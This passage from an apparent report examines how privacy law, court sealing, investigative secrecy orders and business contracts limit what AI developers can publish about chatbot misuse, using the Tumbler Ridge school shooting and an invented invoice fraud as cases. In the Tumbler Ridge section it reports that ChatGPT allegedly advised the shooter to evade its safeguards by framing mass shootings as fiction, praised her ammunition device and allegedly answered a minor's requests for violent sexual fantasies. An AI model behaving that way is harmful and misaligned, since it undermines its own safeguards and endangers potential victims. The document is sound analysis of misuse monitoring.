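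These rules do not apply to anonymous information. Under the GDPR, information is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved. A published story may not meet this test even if it omits the person's name. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office issued a press release accusing a Greek scientist of misusing a research grant. It left out her name but gave her sex, her nationality, the size of the grant, and the fact that her father worked at the institution concerned, and a journalist worked out who she was. The General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the press release contained no personal data. The Court of Justice overturned that finding in March 2024 because people in her field could have identified her from such details without much effort.

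A case decided in September 2025, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and somebody keeps the key. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It gave some of them to the accounting firm Deloitte under codes. The Court of Justice held that such data can be personal for one holder and not for another. For the Board, which had the key, the comments were still personal data, and it should have told people at the outset who might receive them. For Deloitte, the answer depended on whether it had a realistic way of identifying the writers. (The case fell under a sister regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way.)

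The ruling makes it easier to give coded conversations to a university that has no key and promises not to look for one. It helps much less with publication, because a published document also reaches the people most able to decode it, including victims, colleagues and competitors.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative test into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company merely because a later recipient could identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went well beyond what the Court had decided.

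Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic principles can reach €20 million or four percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody disputes that the GDPR covers chatbots, so for users in Europe it is more clearly binding than the American Act.

### One fraud, published three ways

Suppose the forty contractors the hypothetical invoice fraudster wrote to all live in France, and the developer is American. The developer then has to consider both countries' laws.

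| Publication | Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots | GDPR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | Contents, so the developer needs consent or another exception | Personal data about several people, including an alleged crime | Barred |
| An account of the scheme without names | Perhaps still contents, since it conveys what the messages meant | Anonymous only if nobody could reasonably work out who is meant | Risky |
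| "We banned 412 accounts for invoice fraud" | Nobody's contents or records | Anonymous | Free |

Deleting the names from the transcript would not make it safe to publish. Any of the forty contractors could paste a sentence from it into the search box of their own email and find the letter. People also reveal who they are through what they ask about. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches. If the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, the main American obstacle to publishing the transcript disappears, but the European ones remain.

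Developers have a real decision to make about accounts that leave out names. "A fraudster used our model to imitate a supplier's emails" is safe to publish in Europe but almost useless to a contractor. Adding the trade, the region, the month and the wording of the letter would help other contractors recognise the scheme. It would also let the supplier's customers identify the supplier, and might let the supplier work out which former employee had the emails. Under the American Act, even the vague version conveys the purport of what the fraudster typed. A court might well decide that a story nobody can trace to a user does not divulge that user's communication, but that exception isn't written into the Act. Developers regularly publish accounts of this kind, and evidently consider the risk acceptable.

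Neither law prevents the count. The developer has to process personal data to produce it, but already reviews accounts to enforce its rules, and the GDPR generally treats compiling statistics as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data.

Nor does the American ban apply to the victims. The contractors can publish the letters they received whenever they like.

### Counting conversations without reading them

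A count of bans covers only misuse that a developer has already recognised. To learn what else people do with a model, developers use software to summarise ordinary conversations, as Anthropic does to spot click farms. The best-known tool for doing this without showing the conversations to staff is Anthropic's, introduced in *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024).

Clio protects privacy at several points. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations, and Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model checks the summaries of the remaining groups for private information. An analyst can see what share of conversations were about building mobile apps, for example, but not who was building them.

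Tamkin and colleagues tried this on a million conversations with Claude. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. It has since applied the same approach to its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people give to Claude. OpenAI uses a related method. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), it de-identified about a million messages and classified them with software, without letting the researchers read them.

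The minimum group size protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it also makes the worst misuse harder to study, because such misuse is usually rare. Suppose a developer handles a billion conversations a month, analyses a random million of them, and publishes only groups with at least 20 conversations. The figures below are invented.

| Misuse | Conversations in the month | Expected in the sample | Chance that the group appears |
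|---|---|---|---|
| Fake product reviews | 400,000 | 400 | Practically certain |
| Romance scams | 50,000 | 50 | Practically certain |
| Writing ransomware | 15,000 | 15 | About 1 in 8 |
| Planning a mass killing | 300 | 0.3 | Practically none |

The fake reviews and romance scams make up 97 percent of the misuse conversations, so the published data are nearly complete by volume. But in most months the data would include neither of the two most dangerous activities, and a reader who used them to judge risk would conclude that fake reviews were the main problem.

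Analysing all billion conversations would return the ransomware conversations to the results, but might not return those about planned killings. If six people had those 300 conversations, a rule that required 20 different accounts would still delete the group, and a lone attacker falls below any minimum higher than one. The conversations also may not form a group of their own. Clio puts every conversation into some group, so a few questions about growing a pathogen could end up among thousands about microbiology homework, under a summary that mentions only the homework.

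Stronger privacy guarantees make this harder still. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, a system that does a similar job under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one user can affect what the system publishes. In the simplest version, adding or removing one user can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If a developer wants its report to show a lone attacker 95 percent of the time, the report will fail to show him 5 percent of the time. When there is no attacker, the report can correctly show none at most 2.7 times as often, or about 14 percent of the time. It would therefore show a nonexistent attacker at least 86 percent of the time. No design that meets the guarantee can avoid this, because the guarantee requires hiding the presence of any one person.

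Developers can report rare misuse more simply by publishing only a count. A model writes a group's summary from its members' conversations, so if the group has only six people, the summary may reveal who one of them is by repeating a distinctive detail. A count carries much less risk. "Six accounts worldwide, banned for planning mass killings" identifies nobody, provided that the developer does not add the countries and dates. Investigators would have to find the six accounts by other means, such as classifiers, but the developer could then publish the figure without applying a minimum group size.

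### Twenty million conversations for the lawyers

Privacy law does not always keep users' conversations inside an AI company. A court in New York has ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in copyright litigation that combines 16 lawsuits by newspapers, authors and others.

The newspapers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, and they later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the newspapers accepted. In October the two sides disagreed about whether the plaintiffs would receive the whole sample or only the conversations that a search had shown to be relevant. The newspapers estimated that such conversations made up 0.001 to 0.006 percent, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

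Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample of ChatGPT conversations. She considered all of it relevant because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people generally do with ChatGPT. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Judge Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited its use. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephones the government taps.

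OpenAI (2025) argued in its brief against the order that de-identification was a weaker safeguard than the court supposed. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not a medical history, a trading strategy or a company's source code. The objection is fair, and it would apply equally to a developer that published conversations de-identified in the same way.

In opposing the demand for 20 million conversations by people who had done nothing wrong, the brief relies on the rule that evidence demands must be proportionate and does not cite the Stored Communications Act. That is surprising because the Act would have been a powerful objection. It has no exception for civil lawsuits, and courts have used it to block demands for stored emails and private messages. OpenAI may have thought that its terms of service supplied the users' consent, or that the argument would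 fail, but it later cited the Act to keep one killer's conversations sealed.

The public will not see these conversations. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the order lets the *Times*'s outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire see them, but the newspaper may not release the data outside the court process. Lee adds that the authors' side receives the same set. The experts are looking for copied text and for signs that ChatGPT replaces newspapers and books. If an expert found a fraud, the protective order would prevent them from writing an article about it.

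Even a researcher with full access to the sample could learn only a limited amount about misuse from it. It runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so it predates most of the AI agents that hackers now use. PPC Land reports that it excludes customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business, as well as everyone who uses OpenAI's models through the API, which connects them to other companies' software. It probably also lacks many conversations that users deleted, because the court did not order OpenAI to stop erasing them until May 2025, and users with something to hide have more reason than others to delete their conversations.

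Random sampling leaves out most of the remaining records of a typical case. If OpenAI had kept 20 billion conversations, the sample would contain one in a thousand. If the invoice fraudster had written each of his forty letters in a separate conversation, there would be a 96 percent chance that the sample contained none of them.

The dispute may also reduce what OpenAI can see in future. PPC Land reports that the company responded by speeding up work on encryption that would make users' conversations unreadable even to its own staff. Automated systems would look for misuse, and a small team would review only the most serious cases. If OpenAI builds this, there would be no readable conversation to publish, count or give to a court when the software misses a fraud.

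## Court files and police investigations

A protective order stops the lawyers who receive those 20 million conversations from publishing them. In December 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco made public a much smaller set, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. Court procedure explains most of the difference. Before an American trial, the two sides must show each other their evidence in a stage called discovery, and outsiders generally have no right to see what they exchange. But once a party files a document to persuade the judge, anyone may read it unless the judge seals it.

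### How the facts of Tumbler Ridge came out

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), the family of a girl she later wounded in a school shooting says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". The family also says that a safety team read the conversations and urged managers to tell the police, but that the company's leaders closed the account instead. OpenAI confirms that it considered alerting the police and did not, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). The claim that leaders overruled the safety team is still an allegation.

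The teenager opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

The public learned of the ban later that month from the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI then confirmed part of the story, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a law firm's page that invites victims' families to get in touch. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI published its explanation of when it makes referrals on April 28, and seven families sued the next day.

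Even then, outsiders knew almost nothing of what she had typed. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) noted in April that the contents of the second account were still unknown. The magazine published some of them that autumn in two articles, which reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get past its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction and had called her 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute".

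A regulator with legal powers obtained less information than the magazine did. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the documents in September. In October, OpenAI asked a court to review the order. The company may have good legal grounds, such as doubts about the commissioner's jurisdiction, but it did not respond when The Canadian Press asked for comment. Wanting to keep the conversations from the public would not by itself explain the refusal, because a regulator can read documents without publishing them.

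The investigation of the shooting cannot explain why OpenAI said nothing publicly in the eight months before it. Privacy law might have prevented the company from naming the user, but it would not have prevented it from saying that it had banned someone over talk of gun violence and had decided against a referral. OpenAI did not usually publish such decisions, and nobody outside the company could have known to ask about this one.

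### The ruling of December 3

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. The province and the local school board sued on September 21. Their filings quoted the conversations, and OpenAI asked the court to keep those passages sealed.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) that a party seeking to seal material bearing on the merits of a case must show compelling reasons, supported by specific facts. Sealing material relevant only to a discovery dispute requires a weaker justification, called good cause. OpenAI had to meet the stricter test, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that it had not.

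OpenAI had offered three grounds for sealing. On the police investigation, Corley noted that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had not asked for sealing and that the province opposed it. She called OpenAI's reliance on British Columbia's privacy law a "vague reference". The sealing requests had been pending for more than a month, and she found that "no British Columbia entity or individual has asserted any privacy interest", according to The Canadian Press. She also thought a blanket request was especially unsuitable because the press had already published so much of the material.

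She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, she also found that the company had not shown that it lacked the power to consent to disclosure itself. The second finding could matter more in the long run, because even if the Act did cover chatbots, it would barely restrain a company that could give its own consent.

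Corley allowed narrow redactions. The "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives and other weapons stays sealed for now, as do some details about living people. The plaintiffs also asked her to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

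The judge set December 8 for the release of the court documents that quote the conversations, but not the complete logs. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, explains that the two sides had seven days to discuss redactions to the complete logs and 14 days to argue for each item they wanted to keep sealed. The plaintiffs were due to file new versions of their complaints, with long quotations, on December 8.

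Some of the newly public material helps OpenAI. A less redacted version of its request to dismiss the lawsuits came out on December 7. In it, IT之家 reports, the company says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote selectively. It also says that her use fell by over 90 percent after she complained about a new model in autumn 2025 and announced that she would switch to other AI tools. These numbers would be easier to interpret alongside the number of requests that ChatGPT answered. Each refusal was also an opportunity for OpenAI's systems to notice her.

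Corley's ruling leaves open the main questions in the lawsuits, including whether OpenAI is liable and whether it had a duty to warn anyone. For that duty, the plaintiffs rely on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill a woman. Corley also did not hold that the Stored Communications Act can never cover a chatbot. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada, where it says most of the witnesses are. Other judges need not follow Corley's ruling, and developers do not have to publish conversations that nobody has put before a court.

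Court files can also stay sealed because no one asks to open them, even when neither side would object. In a defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia, the court sealed part of the record in November 2024. A law clinic at New York University, which had no stake in the case, asked the court to unseal it, and neither side objected. The judge held a hearing five months after the sealing and granted the request in *Order Unsealing Records* (2025). Without the clinic's request, the papers might still be sealed.

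### What an investigation forbids a developer to say

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company cited an investigation in which investigators had made no request to the court. Investigators who do want confidentiality have several legal tools, most of which protect information about the steps of the investigation rather than about the underlying crime.

Nondisclosure orders are the tool most likely to bind an AI company. Section 2705(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the Stored Communications Act, lets a court forbid a provider to tell anyone else that it has received a warrant, subpoena or court order. The court must do so if it has reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation or unduly delay a trial.

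The order lasts as long as the court thinks appropriate, and many orders used to be indefinite. When Microsoft challenged the practice in 2016, it said it had received 2,576 secrecy orders in 18 months, 68 percent of them with no end date. Since 2017 the Justice Department has instructed federal prosecutors to ask for a year or less in most cases. Section 2705(b) applies only to the two kinds of service that the rest of the Act covers, so if chatbots fall outside the Act, prosecutors will need another legal basis for requiring secrecy from the companies that run them.

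Sealing a warrant keeps the application, which usually sets out the evidence against the suspect, out of the public court file. The appeals court that covers California has held that the public has no right to see such papers during an investigation but generally does afterwards. Sealing alone does not stop the company that received the warrant from talking about it, so prosecutors often ask for a nondisclosure order as well.

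A developer that hands over records in answer to a federal grand jury subpoena may talk about it, unless a court has issued a nondisclosure order. A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to charge someone with a serious federal crime. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires secrecy from the jurors, interpreters, court reporters and others who record or transcribe the proceedings, government lawyers, and officials who receive information to help those lawyers. The rule does not allow secrecy to be imposed on anyone else, including witnesses. Some states, however, do restrict grand jury witnesses.

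| Tool | Whom it binds | What it keeps secret | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure order | The company that received the demand | That the demand exists | As the court sets, now usually up to a year |
| Sealed warrant | The court's staff and normally the prosecutors | The warrant papers | Often until charges or the end of the case |
| Federal grand jury secrecy | Jurors, staff and government lawyers | What happens before the grand jury | Indefinitely, with exceptions |
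| National-security demand | The company that received it | That the demand exists, and the exact number of such demands | Often years |
| Police request to wait | Nobody, in law | Whatever the police ask | As long as the company agrees |

None of these tools forbids a developer from describing misuse it found itself. Suppose the FBI serves a warrant for the invoice fraudster's account in June, a month after the ban, with a one-year nondisclosure order. The developer may not tell him or anyone else about the warrant, and it may not write that it is "helping a federal investigation". But because it learned about the forty letters from its own review in May, the order does not stop it from describing the scheme in its next threat report or including the account in a total.

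The distinction is harder to apply when the police discover the fraud before the developer does. If the developer first learned of the account from the warrant, any description of the fraud would come close to revealing the warrant. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), which concerned a Florida reporter who had testified to a grand jury and wanted to publish what he had known beforehand. The Court held that the state could not permanently forbid him from doing so once the grand jury's term had ended. The ruling did not cover what a witness learns only by taking part in the proceedings.

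A cautious lawyer might still advise the developer to leave out the whole case, since a suspect who reads about his own scheme may guess that the police are interested. This precaution is sometimes sensible, but it makes the order look broader than it is.

When the police merely ask a company to delay publishing a case, the company can refuse. It will usually agree, and usually should, because a few months' delay does the public little harm and an early report could ruin an arrest. But readers can't tell a delayed case from one that the company never meant to publish. The company could say in its eventual report how long it held the case back at the request of the police.

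Companies can normally also publish totals of the ordinary demands they receive, even if many of the individual demands are secret. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for records, 146 for contents and 28 emergency requests. An OpenAI report for the previous six months lists 224, 75 and 10. The total rose from 309 to 794, and publishing it did not warn any suspect. The older report also shows that OpenAI handed over data for 62 of the 75 requests for contents, but for only one of the ten emergency requests.

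National-security demands are the exception. These include FBI letters that demand account records and orders from the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance. A company that has received them may publish only rough ranges, in one of several formats set by American law. The least precise format separates different kinds of demand and counts each in bands of 1,000, beginning with 0–999. A company that combines all the demands can use bands of 250 for each half-year, or bands of 100 for a whole year if it waits another year before publishing. Under the half-yearly format, a developer with one demand and a developer with 249 would report the same range. The appeals court for the western states ruled in 2023 that the government could stop Twitter from publishing its exact numbers. The limit applies only to the government's demands, so a developer can still publish how many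 spies it has banned.

### Two hundred referrals

Developers also start police investigations. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, how many it had made in earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations it had drawn them from.

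An earlier figure would help only partly, because the number of referrals also depends on the criteria. OpenAI said in April that it may refer a user who has not specified a target, a method and a time. If reviewers apply such flexible criteria more broadly after Tumbler Ridge, referrals will rise even with the same number of dangerous users.

OpenAI also claimed that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man left custody on August 13 after 54 days, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The police therefore detained him around June 20, so OpenAI must have referred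 him before the quarter it was counting, and he cannot be one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and an arrest does not establish that there was a plot to disrupt, though he may well have been dangerous.

The count of referrals would also have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because OpenAI decided not to refer her. To judge how well the company makes these decisions, an outsider would need to know how many cases its investigators examined closely but did not refer, and what became of those users, where known. Publishing the number of such cases would identify nobody, and police would have no obvious reason to object.

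OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027 and cover July to December 2026, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing any particular statistic, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Compulsory reporting already produces much larger and more regular figures. OpenAI filed 126,597 child-safety reports with the national clearing house in the first half of 2026, but those figures do not cover planned shootings.

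### Good reasons to keep quiet

The Brazilian farmer's case is also a good argument for secrecy. Even if a court clears him, a published log of his conversations would affect him for the rest of his life. Many people whom developers flag have done less than he is accused of, since people also ask about violence when they are writing a novel, feel afraid, or have read the news. Most of them will never face a charge, so they will never have a trial in which to clear their names. The US Supreme Court made the same point in 1979 when it said that grand jury secrecy protects people from public ridicule if the grand jury declines to charge them.

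Publishing a chat log can also damage a trial. Jurors who have read its worst lines may find it hard to forget them, even if the judge excludes the log or the rest of the log changes their meaning. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's answers. Newspaper readers would usually see even less. This concern is weaker in Tumbler Ridge because the shooter is dead and will not stand trial. It still applies to the province's lawsuit, because the province has asked for a jury and OpenAI already says that the other side quotes selectively.

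Victims have their own claim to privacy and are best placed to say how far it goes. In the case described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the woman suing OpenAI appears only as Doe, so that she can describe a stalker's use of the chatbot without giving her name. In Tumbler Ridge, the survivors and families wanted the conversations published with specific passages removed. A company has a weak argument when it cites victims' privacy to withhold material that the victims want released.

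Imitation is the hardest of these worries to assess. Towers and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, found that an American mass killing with firearms raised the chance of another for about 13 days. Lankford and Tomek (2018) found no statistically significant evidence of this effect in mass killings from 2006 to 2013. The evidence is too mixed to justify hiding the fact that a killer used a chatbot. It better supports leaving out what a copycat would want most, such as weapons advice and admiring detail about the attacker. OpenAI is cutting back what ChatGPT tells users about past mass attacks. Corley's redactions cover the weapons advice, but they came after *Mother Jones* had reported how the shooter got around ChatGPT's safeguards.

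### Thirty-eight lawsuits about one shooting

Court files contain evidence that developers' reports leave out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports describe what a user did and when the company stopped it, but they don't show employees disagreeing about whether to call the police. Discovery can force a company to hand over emails about these disagreements, and lawyers can question the employees under oath. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the public has also begun to learn how a model answered one dangerous user over many months, including its refusals.

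Plaintiffs write complaints to win, however, and often before they have seen the evidence. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the province said in September it would revise its complaint once it had the chat logs. The headings of the province's eight legal claims match, in wording and order, the first eight in a complaint that a victim's family had filed in April. By Sharma's count, the province's lawsuit was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Someone who measured AI misuse by counting lawsuits would count one shooter 38 times, and repeated allegations would look like independent confirmation. OpenAI has also filed dozens of motions, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

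Lawsuits also cover only a narrow range of misuse. Somebody has to suffer serious harm, discover that the person responsible used a chatbot, and find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing. Edelson, the firm that appealed to families after Tumbler Ridge, also represents the woman in the stalking case, so one firm's choice of clients can noticeably affect which misuse gets into the files. The three contractors who paid the invoice fraudster don't know that a chatbot wrote the letters. Even if they found out, each might have lost less than a lawsuit would cost.

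Misuse that a developer stops in time rarely leads to a lawsuit. If any of OpenAI's 200 referrals prevented a killing, there is no bereaved family to sue, and any criminal case may end in a plea that leaves few documents. Civil court files therefore record far more of a developer's failures than its successes, while developers choose what goes into their threat reports and can favour the successes. Even combined, the two sources are not a representative sample, because both contain little routine fraud or small-scale harassment.

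Settlements can stop new details from becoming public. Most American civil suits that survive the early stages settle, often with a promise of confidentiality. If OpenAI settled with the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs before trial, the documents already unsealed would remain public, but emails the lawyers had received in discovery and never filed would probably stay private.

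## Evidence held under business contracts

Business contracts impose confidentiality in advance, whereas settlements impose it after something has gone wrong. A developer that sells a model to companies promises to keep their prompts and outputs confidential, and sometimes not to store them at all. The 20 million ChatGPT logs don't include these customers' conversations. Business terms also cover individuals, since anyone who obtains an API key from Anthropic accepts them, including a scammer working alone.

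### What the developers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them, or where a law or an official order requires it. When disclosure is legally required, Anthropic must normally tell the customer and cooperate with the customer's efforts to prevent or narrow it. The confidentiality clause has no exception for misuse and still applies after the contract ends.

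OpenAI starts from the same rule but makes an exception for "Abusive Customer Content", which includes prompts and outputs that break the law, OpenAI's policies or other people's rights. After suspending or terminating the customer's access, OpenAI may share information about such content if the law requires it or "as reasonably necessary to protect the Services or any third party from harm". OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 did not contain this exception, but it appears in the May 2025 agreement and in the version for federal agencies that the US government approved in April 2026.

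A warning to a victim's bank would fit this exception easily, and a threat report might fit if it helped people recognise a scam. A yearly count of frauds is harder to justify as protecting anyone. But OpenAI may not need the exception for a count, because the confidentiality clause covers what the customer disclosed to OpenAI, and OpenAI would have calculated the total itself.

On a strict reading, Anthropic's threat reports appear to conflict with its own terms. The studio behind the dating apps was probably a business customer, which would make its prompts confidential, yet Anthropic described how the studio used Claude. The studio is unlikely to challenge this, because it had broken the same contract and Anthropic limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI takes a larger risk, since its liability cap does not apply to wilful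 misconduct. Both companies' standard terms require arbitration for most disputes, and arbitration is usually private, so courts will rarely decide what these clauses allow.

The confidentiality promise probably matters more when the customer is honest and someone else has misused its account, because the developer wants to keep that customer.

Under a separate data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) acts as a "data processor", meaning that it handles personal data on the customer's behalf and follows the customer's instructions unless a law requires otherwise. It must tell the customer about data breaches and, where legally permitted, about binding police demands. Where American privacy laws apply, OpenAI must also get contractual promises, including one not to re-identify people, from anyone with whom it shares de-identified customer data. The readers of a threat report cannot give such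 promises. California's privacy law contains a similar requirement, so the parties could not simply delete the clause.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Zero data retention has exceptions, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The company may still keep data where the law requires it or where its automated safety systems have flagged a conversation, in which case it may keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results from its classifiers.

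A customer with zero data retention can therefore leave a record of misuse, but only if a classifier recognises it at the time. If the invoice fraudster's pattern became obvious only with the fortieth letter, the first thirty-nine would already be gone. The surviving evidence from these accounts is skewed towards misuse that can be recognised from a single exchange.

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that this was too risky for its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires conversations to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, because espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

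Customers with sensitive data objected to the 30-day retention rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI announced a system in August for monitoring its frontier models without retaining customers' prompts, and that Anthropic followed at the start of September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers who adopt Anthropic's system keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software checks the logs for misuse. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else who uses these models.

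Unlike zero data retention, the new system keeps conversations long enough for software to find patterns. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. If an alert shows a bank that an employee has been using Claude to break into another company, the bank can dismiss the employee without disclosing why.

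Customers hold other evidence. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a company's ChatGPT Enterprise administrators may be able to read, share and remove what its staff wrote. The duty of confidentiality protects the customer. Subject to its duties to other people, the customer can therefore publish its own conversations or let the developer do so, but it rarely has a reason to.

### When another company sells the model

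Many businesses buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and who handles their conversations depends on which product they choose. The first two rows below come from Anthropic. The other two describe AI models in general and come from BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

| How the customer gets the model | Who handles the conversations | What the developer can see |
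|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic directly, through Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS, or in the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud | Anthropic | Whatever the retention terms allow |
| Through Amazon Bedrock, or in the Google-managed version on Google Cloud | Amazon or Google | Stored conversations stay with the cloud company |
| Inside another firm's software | That firm and whoever runs the model | Perhaps the prompts, but usually not who the firm's customers are |
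| On the customer's own computers | The customer | Nothing |

Anthropic's 30-day rule also applies when customers use its models through Amazon, but the stored conversations stay in Amazon's systems, and Anthropic refers customers to Amazon for the details. Anthropic's threat reports and ban totals may therefore include little of the misuse that happens through Amazon, and readers cannot tell how much they include.

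Software firms that build a model into their products may know no more about its misuse than the developer does, because, as BSA notes, many of them have promised their own customers not to look at the data. BSA made these points when objecting to draft government guidance that asked developers to monitor misuse, so it had an interest in making monitoring sound impractical. Its broader claim that developers generally cannot track how other companies use their models now looks too strong, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of businesses misusing theirs.

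### A stolen key

Suppose the invoice fraudster, banned in May, buys a stolen API key in June. The key belongs to a small firm that makes booking software for dentists and buys model access directly from the developer. For nine days he uses the key to write letters to another 300 contractors.

The dental software firm notices when its bill jumps. Its systems have no copy of the letters, because the fraudster's requests went straight to the developer. The firm cancels the key and tells the developer, as both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms require, but those terms don't require it to tell anyone else. Data-breach laws probably don't either, since he used the firm's account without taking anybody's personal data.

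The firm also has reasons to keep quiet. It is responsible for everything that happens under its account. An OpenAI customer must also cover certain claims that other people bring against OpenAI over misuse of the service, so publicity could lead to a claim from a defrauded contractor that the firm has to pay. OpenAI's contract also forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Read literally, this term would require the firm to get OpenAI's consent before announcing that someone had stolen its OpenAI key.

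The developer knows when the requests came in and, if the retention terms allow it, what they contained. Whether it may describe them depends on whether a thief's prompts count as the customer's confidential information. OpenAI defines an "End User" as any party who uses the service under the customer's account. That seems to include the fraudster, which would make his prompts the dental firm's confidential information. OpenAI's exception for abusive content would apply only if OpenAI had suspended or terminated the firm's access, and replacing one key may not count. Anthropic has no such exception, but its definition covers submissions by the customer and "its Users", and a thief is arguably neither. Anthropic might therefore be freer than OpenAI to describe this fraud.

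Either developer could ask the dental firm for permission or, without naming the firm, warn the supplier whose name is on the letters. Someone at the developer would first have to read the prompts and recognise the fraud. If the firm had bought Claude through Amazon, Amazon would hold any stored prompts. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the prompts would be in the firm's own storage, and the people who lost the key would receive the alert.

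The contractors have only the letters and their bank statements, and the dental firm's name appears in neither. Everyone involved can stay silent without breaking a contract. If they do, the public will see an ordinary invoice scam or nothing at all. Anthropic published one stolen-key case in 2026, but it involved attacks on other organisations, which are more newsworthy than 300 letters about bank details.

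### Secrecy that customers requested

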